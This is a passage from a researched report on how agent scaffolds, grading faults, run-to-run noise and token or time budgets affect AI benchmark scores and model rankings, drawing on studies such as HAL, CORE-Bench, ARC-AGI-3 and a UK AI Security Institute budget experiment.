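The missing runs also affect the size of the gap. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished, and all the incomplete combinations of model, scaffold and level involved Claude. If the attempts lost to the interface fault count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points instead of 28. The 28-point figure leaves them out, which assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That may be too generous, because the fault tended to occur after the software had shortened the agent's history and removed web addresses the agent had found earlier. This shortening happens in long runs, which are probably harder than average. The true gap may lie between the two figures.

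Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs. People usually run these models with it on, so the results may not apply to normal use. A written plan and a separate check might help less when a model already plans and checks its work during extended reasoning.

### Similar scores at very different costs

Some scaffolds produce nearly the same score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But 8 points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

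Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a cap on tokens or spending could make two nearly equal scores very unequal. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. Runs in OpenHands-SDK often failed at verification or hit the turn limit, while runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out.

Comparisons on other coding benchmarks have found somewhat larger gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, reports that changing the scaffold shifted the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues took these two scores from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor.

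The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has made such comparisons on a larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues set it up because researchers had rarely tested different models under the same conditions. Researchers had run four or more of the chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of HAL's nine benchmarks. The team did 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000. It used scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. On three benchmarks, it also used a "generalist" scaffold with the same tools and prompts throughout.

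The specialist scaffold beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gaps were large. For example, GPT-5 scored 46% on the small SWE-bench with the specialist scaffold and 12% with the generalist, according to HAL figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

That 34-point gap is about three times the one Epoch AI found for GPT-5 on the full benchmark. The choice of scaffolds may explain much of the difference, since the gap between the best and worst scaffolds depends on how bad the worst one is. HAL's generalist scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. A poor scaffold can lower a score almost without limit, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that good scaffolds differ much.

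Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models and found that most specialist scaffolds improved accuracy over HAL's generalist scaffold. In some cases, switching to a specialist made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy, which they compare with two years of falling prices for AI models. On ScienceAgentBench, a data-analysis benchmark, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate, but GAIA's specialist helped some models and hurt others. They warn that their results depend on using HAL's generalist as the baseline, and that specialist scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere.

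### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

A scaffold and a grader can together understate what a model can do, as the HAL team found with CORE-Bench. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark from 90 scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the code, and answers questions about the results. The test set has 45 such tasks.

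Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who found the grading faults mentioned earlier, then tried the same model in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The HAL team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports the effects of the new scaffold and the corrected grading separately. With the original grader, the new scaffold raised the score from 42% (19 tasks) to 78% (35 tasks). Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%.

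Most of the corrections concerned answers that the grader had wrongly failed. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the results. If all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other questions were ambiguous, and one task depended on a dataset that was no longer online. These faults had mattered less when the best agents solved only a fifth of the tasks.

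Crediting the scaffold with 36 points and the grading with 17 is uncertain, because the team regraded only the new run. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard still shows a manually checked score for that entry alone. The same grading faults may have lowered the CORE-Agent run's score. If so, correcting the grading first would have raised the 42% and made the scaffold's share look smaller.

Later results suggest that this may have happened. Nadgir and colleagues, who include members of the HAL team, looked for further faults and found errors in 15 tasks. In 20 tasks an agent could take a shortcut, for instance by reading the answer from an existing file. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added 10 new ones, for a total of 39. The table gives percentage scores on this version. The developer's own scaffold is Claude Code for the Claude models and OpenAI's Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

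| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 | 84.6 |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code has fallen from 36 points to 8. The two benchmark versions contain different tasks, and reasoning settings varied between scaffolds, so the comparison is not exact. Each score comes from a single run, and 8 points is only three tasks. Still, the original 36-point gap looks like a poor guide to how much better Claude Code is in general.

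The HAL team had suggested two possible reasons for the original jump. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have started to limit more capable models. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent doesn't fit either explanation well. The most striking gap is now between GPT-5.4's scores of 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI. The CORE-Agent scores alone would make GPT-5.4 look far worse than Opus at reproducing research.

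The trajectories from one task show how this happens. The task asks for an image classifier's accuracy, measured by AUC. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a value from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the program, diagnosed a crash, changed one setting and got the right answer. Opus 4.6 also had broken links in CORE-Agent, but it noticed and recreated them. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 had already computed the correct value for this task when it ran out of time.

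Across all runs, agents that made a targeted repair to the original program succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote it from scratch. Nadgir and colleagues found nearly the same difference on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because harder tasks may force more rewriting. Agents made targeted repairs in 82% of runs in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold apparently influenced how the models approached the work as well as whether they could carry it out.

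A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of that difference is chance, since repeated runs in the same scaffold would also differ on some tasks.

### One standard scaffold, or the best for each model?

If two companies each test their own model in their own scaffold, the higher score may come from a better scaffold rather than a better model. Using the same scaffold for every model removes this source of unfairness. Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the most that current AI can do.

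The objection to a standard scaffold is that it can favour some models, as CORE-Agent appears to favour Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4. The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely linked, so one scaffold would work for every model. After the CORE-Bench result, the team began to consider matching scaffolds to particular models. Developers increasingly release scaffolds alongside their models and can train the two to work together, which would make it even harder to choose a neutral scaffold.

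Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can differ widely between the two approaches. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scores models by how few actions they need compared with human players. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a version adapted to OpenAI's interface. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, the two changes OpenAI had made in July. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapted scaffold, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

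With the standard scaffold, the score also depended heavily on how much reasoning the evaluators requested. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted scaffold, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. How much extra reasoning appeared to help therefore depended on whether the scaffold let the model keep its reasoning. The 62.7% was not a limit on the model's ability to learn these games.

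OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products, because those best match real use. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests support its point about memory. ARC Prize still sees a purpose in the standard version, which gives every model the same minimal interface. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, where deciding what to write down is part of the test. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them separately.

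Adapting a scaffold to a model is different from adapting it to a test, but the same engineering work can do both. A developer who studies failed attempts may change a prompt, a time limit or the handling of missing software. Nadgir and colleagues point out that some of these changes will suit only the quirks of that benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found an extreme case in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose official scaffold had worked examples from the test itself in its prompt. They discarded the results. In a contest for ARC-AGI-3 agents, ARC Prize (2026) gave an award to an entry whose best run had all its extra components switched off. The entry's author had found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

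Choosing the best of several scaffolds also inflates the score, even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose three scaffolds would each solve 80% of tasks in the long run, and an evaluator tests each on 39 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 6.4 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 39) ≈ 0.064). If the errors are independent, the highest of the three scores will be about 5 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the scaffolds tend to fail on the same tasks. Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task inflates the score more. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that this would give both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100% on the corrected CORE-Bench, but nobody could make those choices without already knowing the answers.

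Both problems can be fixed by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. In a partial example of this, Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 configurations of Codex CLI on 19 new tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The scores ranged from 84% to 100%, which suggests that the high results were not limited to the original papers. However, the test provides little evidence about CORE-Agent, because Codex CLI is a general coding product that was not designed around CORE-Bench.

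To predict everyday performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with a fixed scaffold, the one people will actually use. To find a system's maximum ability, they recommend taking its best score across several scaffolds. Running every model in many scaffolds is expensive, but Starace notes that even one alternative can show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. A second scaffold would have been enough to show that GPT-5.4's 51% on CORE-Bench was far too low.

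## Whether a ranking belongs to the model or to the scaffold

Testing with a second scaffold can expose one misleading score, but a leaderboard ranks dozens of models at once. Their order might change with a different scaffold, different tasks or a repeat of the same test. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, provides a way to estimate how much each of these matters.

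### Dividing up the differences

On PaperBench, o1 scored 13.2% with BasicAgent and 24.4% with IterativeAgent, while Claude scored 21.0% and 16.1%. Averaged over the two scaffolds, o1 scored 18.8% and Claude 18.6%, so there is almost no consistent difference between the models. IterativeAgent averaged about 3 points higher than BasicAgent, a consistent difference between the scaffolds. If these two effects simply added up, o1 would have scored about 17% with BasicAgent and 20% with IterativeAgent. It actually scored 4 points less than that with BasicAgent and 4 points more with IterativeAgent. These 4 points are the model–scaffold *interaction*, the extent to which a scaffold suits one model better than another. The interaction is larger here than the effect of the model or the effect of the scaffold.

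With results for individual tasks, the same method can also separate how hard each task is, which tasks suit particular models, and which suit particular scaffolds. Whatever remains is the *residual*, which includes luck. The theory measures the size of each component as a variance.

The claim determines which components count as noise. A library choosing between complete agents should count a good fit between model and scaffold as a real advantage. Someone who claims that Claude is better than o1 at reproducing research must treat that fit as noise, because o1 might do better with another scaffold. Reliability is then the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

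Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give this formula for the reliability of a ranking of models:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models, MT the variance from the model–task interaction, MS the variance from the model–scaffold interaction, and R the residual variance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. The formula omits any effect a scaffold has on all models equally, because that effect doesn't change their order. The variances are in log-odds, a scale on which a success rate of 50% is 0 and one of 73% is about 1. The statistical model for pass/fail results fixes the residual variance on this scale at π²/3, or about 3.29.

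Suppose M is 1, MT is 1 and MS is 0.5. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066), or about 0.63. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve, such a test puts about 79% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Unlimited tasks would remove the terms divided by t but leave the 0.5, so reliability could not exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67. Testing the same 50 tasks in three scaffolds takes 150 attempts per model and gives 0.83. Using those 150 attempts on different tasks in one scaffold would give only 0.65.

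To rank complete agents, Hardy and colleagues count the scaffold variance and the model–scaffold interaction as signal instead of noise. If the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the task–scaffold interaction is 1, the signal in this example doubles to 2. The remaining noise comes from tasks and luck, and 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.95. Results that are excellent evidence about which agent is better can therefore be mediocre evidence about which model is better.

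### Reliability on real leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues fitted these components to 22 benchmarks. Nine came from HAL and included 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The other 13 came from Harbor Index, a collection of 82 hard tasks from many benchmarks. The researchers used these 13 only to check an analysis that pools benchmarks. The table gives the estimates for the HAL benchmarks.

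| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
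| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

All nine benchmarks rank complete agents reliably, but their reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.15 to 0.84. The number of tasks explains little of this range. The two benchmarks with about 300 tasks are among the worst for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard, with 45, is the best. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability for models by at most about 0.10, the gain on TAU-bench. The published figures appear to describe a test in a single scaffold. If so, the formula implies that using three scaffolds would raise the upper limit on GAIA's reliability for models from 0.33 to about 0.59, while unlimited tasks in one scaffold would raise its reliability by less than 0.01.

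The study also introduces *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Reliability can be high on CORE-Bench even though GPT-5.4's score on the corrected version differed by 44 points between scaffolds, because the measure describes a whole group of models and CORE-Bench's scores covered the widest range of any HAL benchmark. One model can rank very differently under two scaffolds while most of the others stay in roughly the same order.

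Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks gives better support for claims about agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for the same number of tasks, reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. About 14 tasks from each HAL benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The ranking from their pooled analysis also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of HAL scores did (mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46). However, each comparison covers only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences is statistically distinguishable from zero.

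### How much two or three scaffolds can settle

The main weakness of these estimates is that they rest on so few scaffolds. Each HAL benchmark has two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58, or from almost no agreement to moderate agreement. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, which provides almost no evidence about whether scaffolds suit models differently. The estimate of 0.38 there must come largely from the statistical method's assumptions.

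*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a similar analysis on safety tests and had the same difficulty. It compared five models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.25, but the interval, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide to show whether the ranking is useless or very good.

The choice of scaffolds matters as well as the number. Most HAL benchmarks compare a specialist scaffold with HAL's generalist, which did badly on some of them. A weak scaffold may hurt some models much more than others, which would make the model–scaffold interaction larger than it is among scaffolds people would choose to use. The figures for models may therefore be too low for a comparison between, say, Claude Code and Codex CLI, but two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to tell.

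Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. If the models in the invented example were closer in ability, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the same benchmark's reliability with 50 tasks and one scaffold would fall from 0.63 to 0.30. Hardy and colleagues therefore limit their results to these leaderboards and this group of models. They also count the same model at two reasoning settings as two models, so some of the variance between "models" is variance between settings.

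SciCode's 0.81 warrants particular caution because every model scored below 10% on the benchmark. Log-odds stretch differences near zero, so a gap of one or two tasks can look large. The study's estimates are lower on the ordinary percentage scale. As with the PSA test, high reliability does not make a ranking valid.

### Noise from run to run

HAL seldom ran the same combination of model, scaffold and task more than once, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate random variation between runs from the rest of the residual. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured that variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a typical standard deviation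 of 1.5 points.

Half of these combinations used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model choose the most likely next token every time, but small rounding differences in hardware and software still change some choices. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. One run then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the benchmark measures. It cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler scaffold.

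Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical noise, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, a 1-point improvement takes 36, and a 5-point improvement takes two. Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If run-to-run variation per task were the same, a 50-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points (1.5 × √10).

Extra runs make a result more precise only for the tasks already in the benchmark, as with o1's PaperBench score. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on those tasks, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider range of similar tasks. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

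*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for a score's standard error that accounts for luck both in the run and in which tasks the designers chose. The squared standard error is (V + W/k) / n, where V is the variance of the success rates from task to task, W is the average variance of repeated attempts at one task, k is the number of attempts per task and n is the number of tasks. If the agent's success rates on the 100 tasks in the library benchmark are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard error is then 5.0 points with one attempt per task and 3.4 with five. Even with unlimited attempts it would be 2.9, because there are still only 100 tasks.

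Five attempts at the same task are not independent evidence, because if the task happens to be easy for this agent, all five are likely to succeed. A common mistake is to count them separately, which gives 500 results and a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, which is much too small. If the agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task, the four extra attempts would add no information.

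A *clustered standard error* corrects this by treating all the attempts at one task as a group and adding a term for how much results in the same group vary together. When every task has the same number of attempts, this is equivalent to averaging the attempts at each task and computing the standard error from the 100 averages, which gives the correct 3.4 points. The same method works for tasks that share a source, such as ten faults in one program. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

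These formulas rely on an approximation that works poorly on small benchmarks. *Position* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions, and most of the HAL benchmarks are smaller than that. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 CORE-Bench tasks, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But an agent with a 93% chance of solving each task would also solve all 39 about once in 17 tries.

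### Stable rankings, unstable scores

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the noise. If the tasks happen to be hard, both scores fall and the difference between them may barely change. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. If two agents' scores each have a standard error of 5 points and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, compared with 7.1 if the results were uncorrelated.

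For the same reason, a ranking can be more reliable than the scores it is made from. When judging an absolute score, Hardy and colleagues also count differences in task difficulty, differences between scaffolds and the task–scaffold interaction as noise. In the invented example, if task difficulty has a variance of 6, the reliability of a model's score with 50 tasks and one scaffold is 0.45, compared with 0.63 for its rank. On the real HAL data, models' scores were less reliable than their ranks on all nine benchmarks, and the scores' reliability was close to zero on several. This matters when deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, which requires its score rather than its rank.

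Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar gap while looking for a cheaper way to test agents. He used results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to test whether an agent's performance on some of the tasks could predict its result on all of them. In one test, he chose the tasks using every scaffold but one, then made predictions for agents in the one he left out.

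Across five such tests, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96. Score predictions were less dependable, accounting for 90% of the variation between agents when he left out one agent at a time, 65% when he left out a whole scaffold, and 54% when he left out a random fifth of the agents. On Online Mind2Web, score predictions for an unfamiliar scaffold were worse than giving every agent the average score, although the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90.

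All these figures use whichever method of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the ranking correlations were 0.85 to 0.91. New scaffolds cannot fully explain why score predictions got worse, because the random splits, which usually left every scaffold represented, gave the lowest figure. On the smaller benchmarks, a fifth of the agents is only a handful, which makes this measure of accuracy erratic.

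Ndzomga's stable rankings are compatible with the low reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for models, because Ndzomga ranked complete agents. His method can predict that GPT-5 in one scaffold will beat Claude in another on the full benchmark, but it does not test whether GPT-5 would still win if both moved to a third scaffold. Seven of his eight benchmarks also come from HAL and have only two scaffolds each, while the eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 101 agents in 23 scaffolds.

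He argues that rankings are easier to defend than scores because a distortion that stretches or shifts every score equally doesn't change their order. This is true of a hard set of tasks or a scaffold that holds every model back to the same degree, but not of a scaffold that suits some models better than others, as IterativeAgent suited o1.

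## How time and token budgets change the score

A model's score depends on what the budget limits as well as how large it is. A time limit puts slower models at a disadvantage, and a token limit does the same to models that use more tokens on a task.

### Four kinds of limit

Evaluators can limit an attempt by wall-clock time, tokens, money or turns, where a turn is one request to the model and its reply. An attempt can use little of one and a lot of another. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured this with agents that build and test power converters in simulation software. They split an attempt's duration into the time the model spends reading its input, generating text and waiting for tools. The generating time is the number of output tokens divided by the model's generation speed.

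On one task, a model running on a small local computer took 80 minutes and a cloud model took 3. The local model generated text more slowly, at 22 tokens a second compared with 55, but it took longer mainly because it wrote 102,000 tokens and the cloud model wrote only 6,000. On another task, locating a fault in a power network, the cloud model spent 3 of its 11 minutes generating text and most of the rest waiting for tools, so faster text generation would have saved little time. Time spent waiting for tools counts toward a time limit but not a token limit.

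Token limits also differ in which tokens they count. A scaffold usually sends the whole history back to the model at every turn, so the 80-minute attempt used almost 14 million input tokens, most of them repeats. Li and colleagues limit only output tokens, and the attempt used less than half of its 230,000-token budget. A limit of 10 million tokens on input and output combined would have ended the attempt early.

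The repeated input also makes token use grow faster than the number of turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 50 turns on SWE-bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, or about 34 times the tokens for five times the turns.

How much an agent can do under a spending limit depends on prices. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, allowed security agents $2.10 per attempt in most of their tests, and buying one web domain's ownership history used $1.29 of that. If a developer halves its token prices, the same money buys twice as many tokens.

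Readers often can't tell which limits applied to a published score. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 69% stated no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit.

### The Security Institute's experiment

In a study published in June 2026, McFadyen and her colleagues tested whether small budgets make models seem less capable than they are. She and most of her colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Agents used tools on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. They had no tools on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields.

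The researchers added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. The first test has 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, where the agent must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string, the flag. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

All the models on the five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold, with three features that gave them more room than usual:

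- The budget was 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. On the cybersecurity tests it was up to 100 million.
- When the history passed 130,000 tokens, a summary by the model replaced the older messages.
- An agent could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times.

Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

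The main result is a *cumulative success curve*, which plots the share of attempts that have succeeded against the tokens used so far. For a benchmark with pass/fail tasks, its height at t tokens is:

S(t) = (number of attempts with a correct submission by t tokens) / (total number of attempts)

Suppose three of four attempts first succeed at 100,000, 400,000 and 3 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve reaches 25% at 100,000 tokens, 50% at 400,000 and 75% at 3 million. This scoring is generous because an agent keeps its credit even if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro.

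To measure whether a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, McFadyen and colleagues compare its height y at the cap with its height at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301. If doubling the budget raises the score from 40% to 43%, the growth rate is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off if this rate is below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

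The table compares the six models' average score at the top of each benchmark's typical published budget range with their average at the study's budget cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
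| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the study raised the budget by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench are better examples of benchmarks where extra tokens barely change the score. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is also a rough figure. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems, and it varied widely between models.

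### Plateaus that come from the rules

A flat curve doesn't show that a model has reached its limit. A turn limit may have stopped the attempts, or the scaffold may have discarded what the model needed, as the standard scaffold did on ARC-AGI-3. For the same reasons, o1's 36-hour run on PaperBench may not show its limit either.

The flat curve on SWE-bench Pro in the Security Institute's study may be partly due to a rule that ended an attempt if the agent submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row without using other tools in between. With feedback, the rule ended 31% of attempts, while only 0.3% ran out of tokens. A larger budget could not help the attempts that the rule had stopped. The agents had probably run out of ideas, but a scaffold that made them start afresh might have made better use of the remaining tokens.

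On The Last Ones, scores levelled off for both the oldest and the newest of the five models. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got stuck. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

A fixed budget can also hide progress between model generations. Suppose an old model and a new one both solve 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens, but with 10 million the old model solves 32% and the new one 50%. A benchmark that stops at 1 million would show no progress. McFadyen and colleagues found a pattern like this on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early while later models generally kept improving. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, newer models almost always gained more from extra tokens (the rank correlation with release date was 0.94). This was mainly because they solved harder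 tasks and solved them more consistently, and less because they used fewer tokens.

On HLE and SWE-bench Pro, however, a model's release date had little to do with how fast its score rose with extra tokens. A trend measured at one budget could therefore be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

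### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can give them all to one attempt or divide them among ten. The usual measure for the second option is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time therefore has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

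The formula applies to one task at a time. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 20%, but its pass@8 is still 20%. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where every task has the same chance of being solved. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that several governments' AI institutes ran together on two unnamed models. On InterCode CTF, a set of 79 hacking puzzles, there were 45 that one model solved on some attempts but not on others, so its pass@k must have been well above its average success rate.

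That higher figure counts as a capability only if someone can recognize the right answer. A flag or a formal proof is easy to check, so the user can discard seven failures and keep the success. A user who has eight legal memos, can't judge them and picks one at random still has only a 20% chance of getting a good one.

Sometimes another model chooses among an agent's k answers, and researchers call the success rate of the chosen answer *best-of-k*. It equals pass@k only if the model picks a correct answer whenever there is one. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among an agent's submissions. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of the credit that agents lost when only their first or last submission counted.

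The Security Institute also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, keeping the total budget the same. At the budget cap, splitting the budget raised average success from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. The gains on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro were about 3 points each.

On the three benchmarks with tools, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total token budget was close to the cap. Each short attempt needed roughly 0.5 to 3 million tokens to make enough progress, compared with about 22,000 on HLE. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who replaces long attempts with many short ones may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

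HealthBench had the largest gain from splitting, from 50% to 78%, but this gain is probably overstated. The researchers compared scores from HealthBench's model judge with those of two stronger judges. On about a third of the submissions compared, the model judge's score was off by more than 0.2 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, too high about as often as too low. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10, where only one of ten attempts has to score above the pass mark. A single upward error can turn a failure into a success, and downward errors on the other nine attempts don't reverse it.

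False passes were negligible on HLE, where the judge wrongly passed only 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions. At that rate, allowing ten attempts would add at most about half a point to the score through grading errors.

### Telling the agent whether it is right

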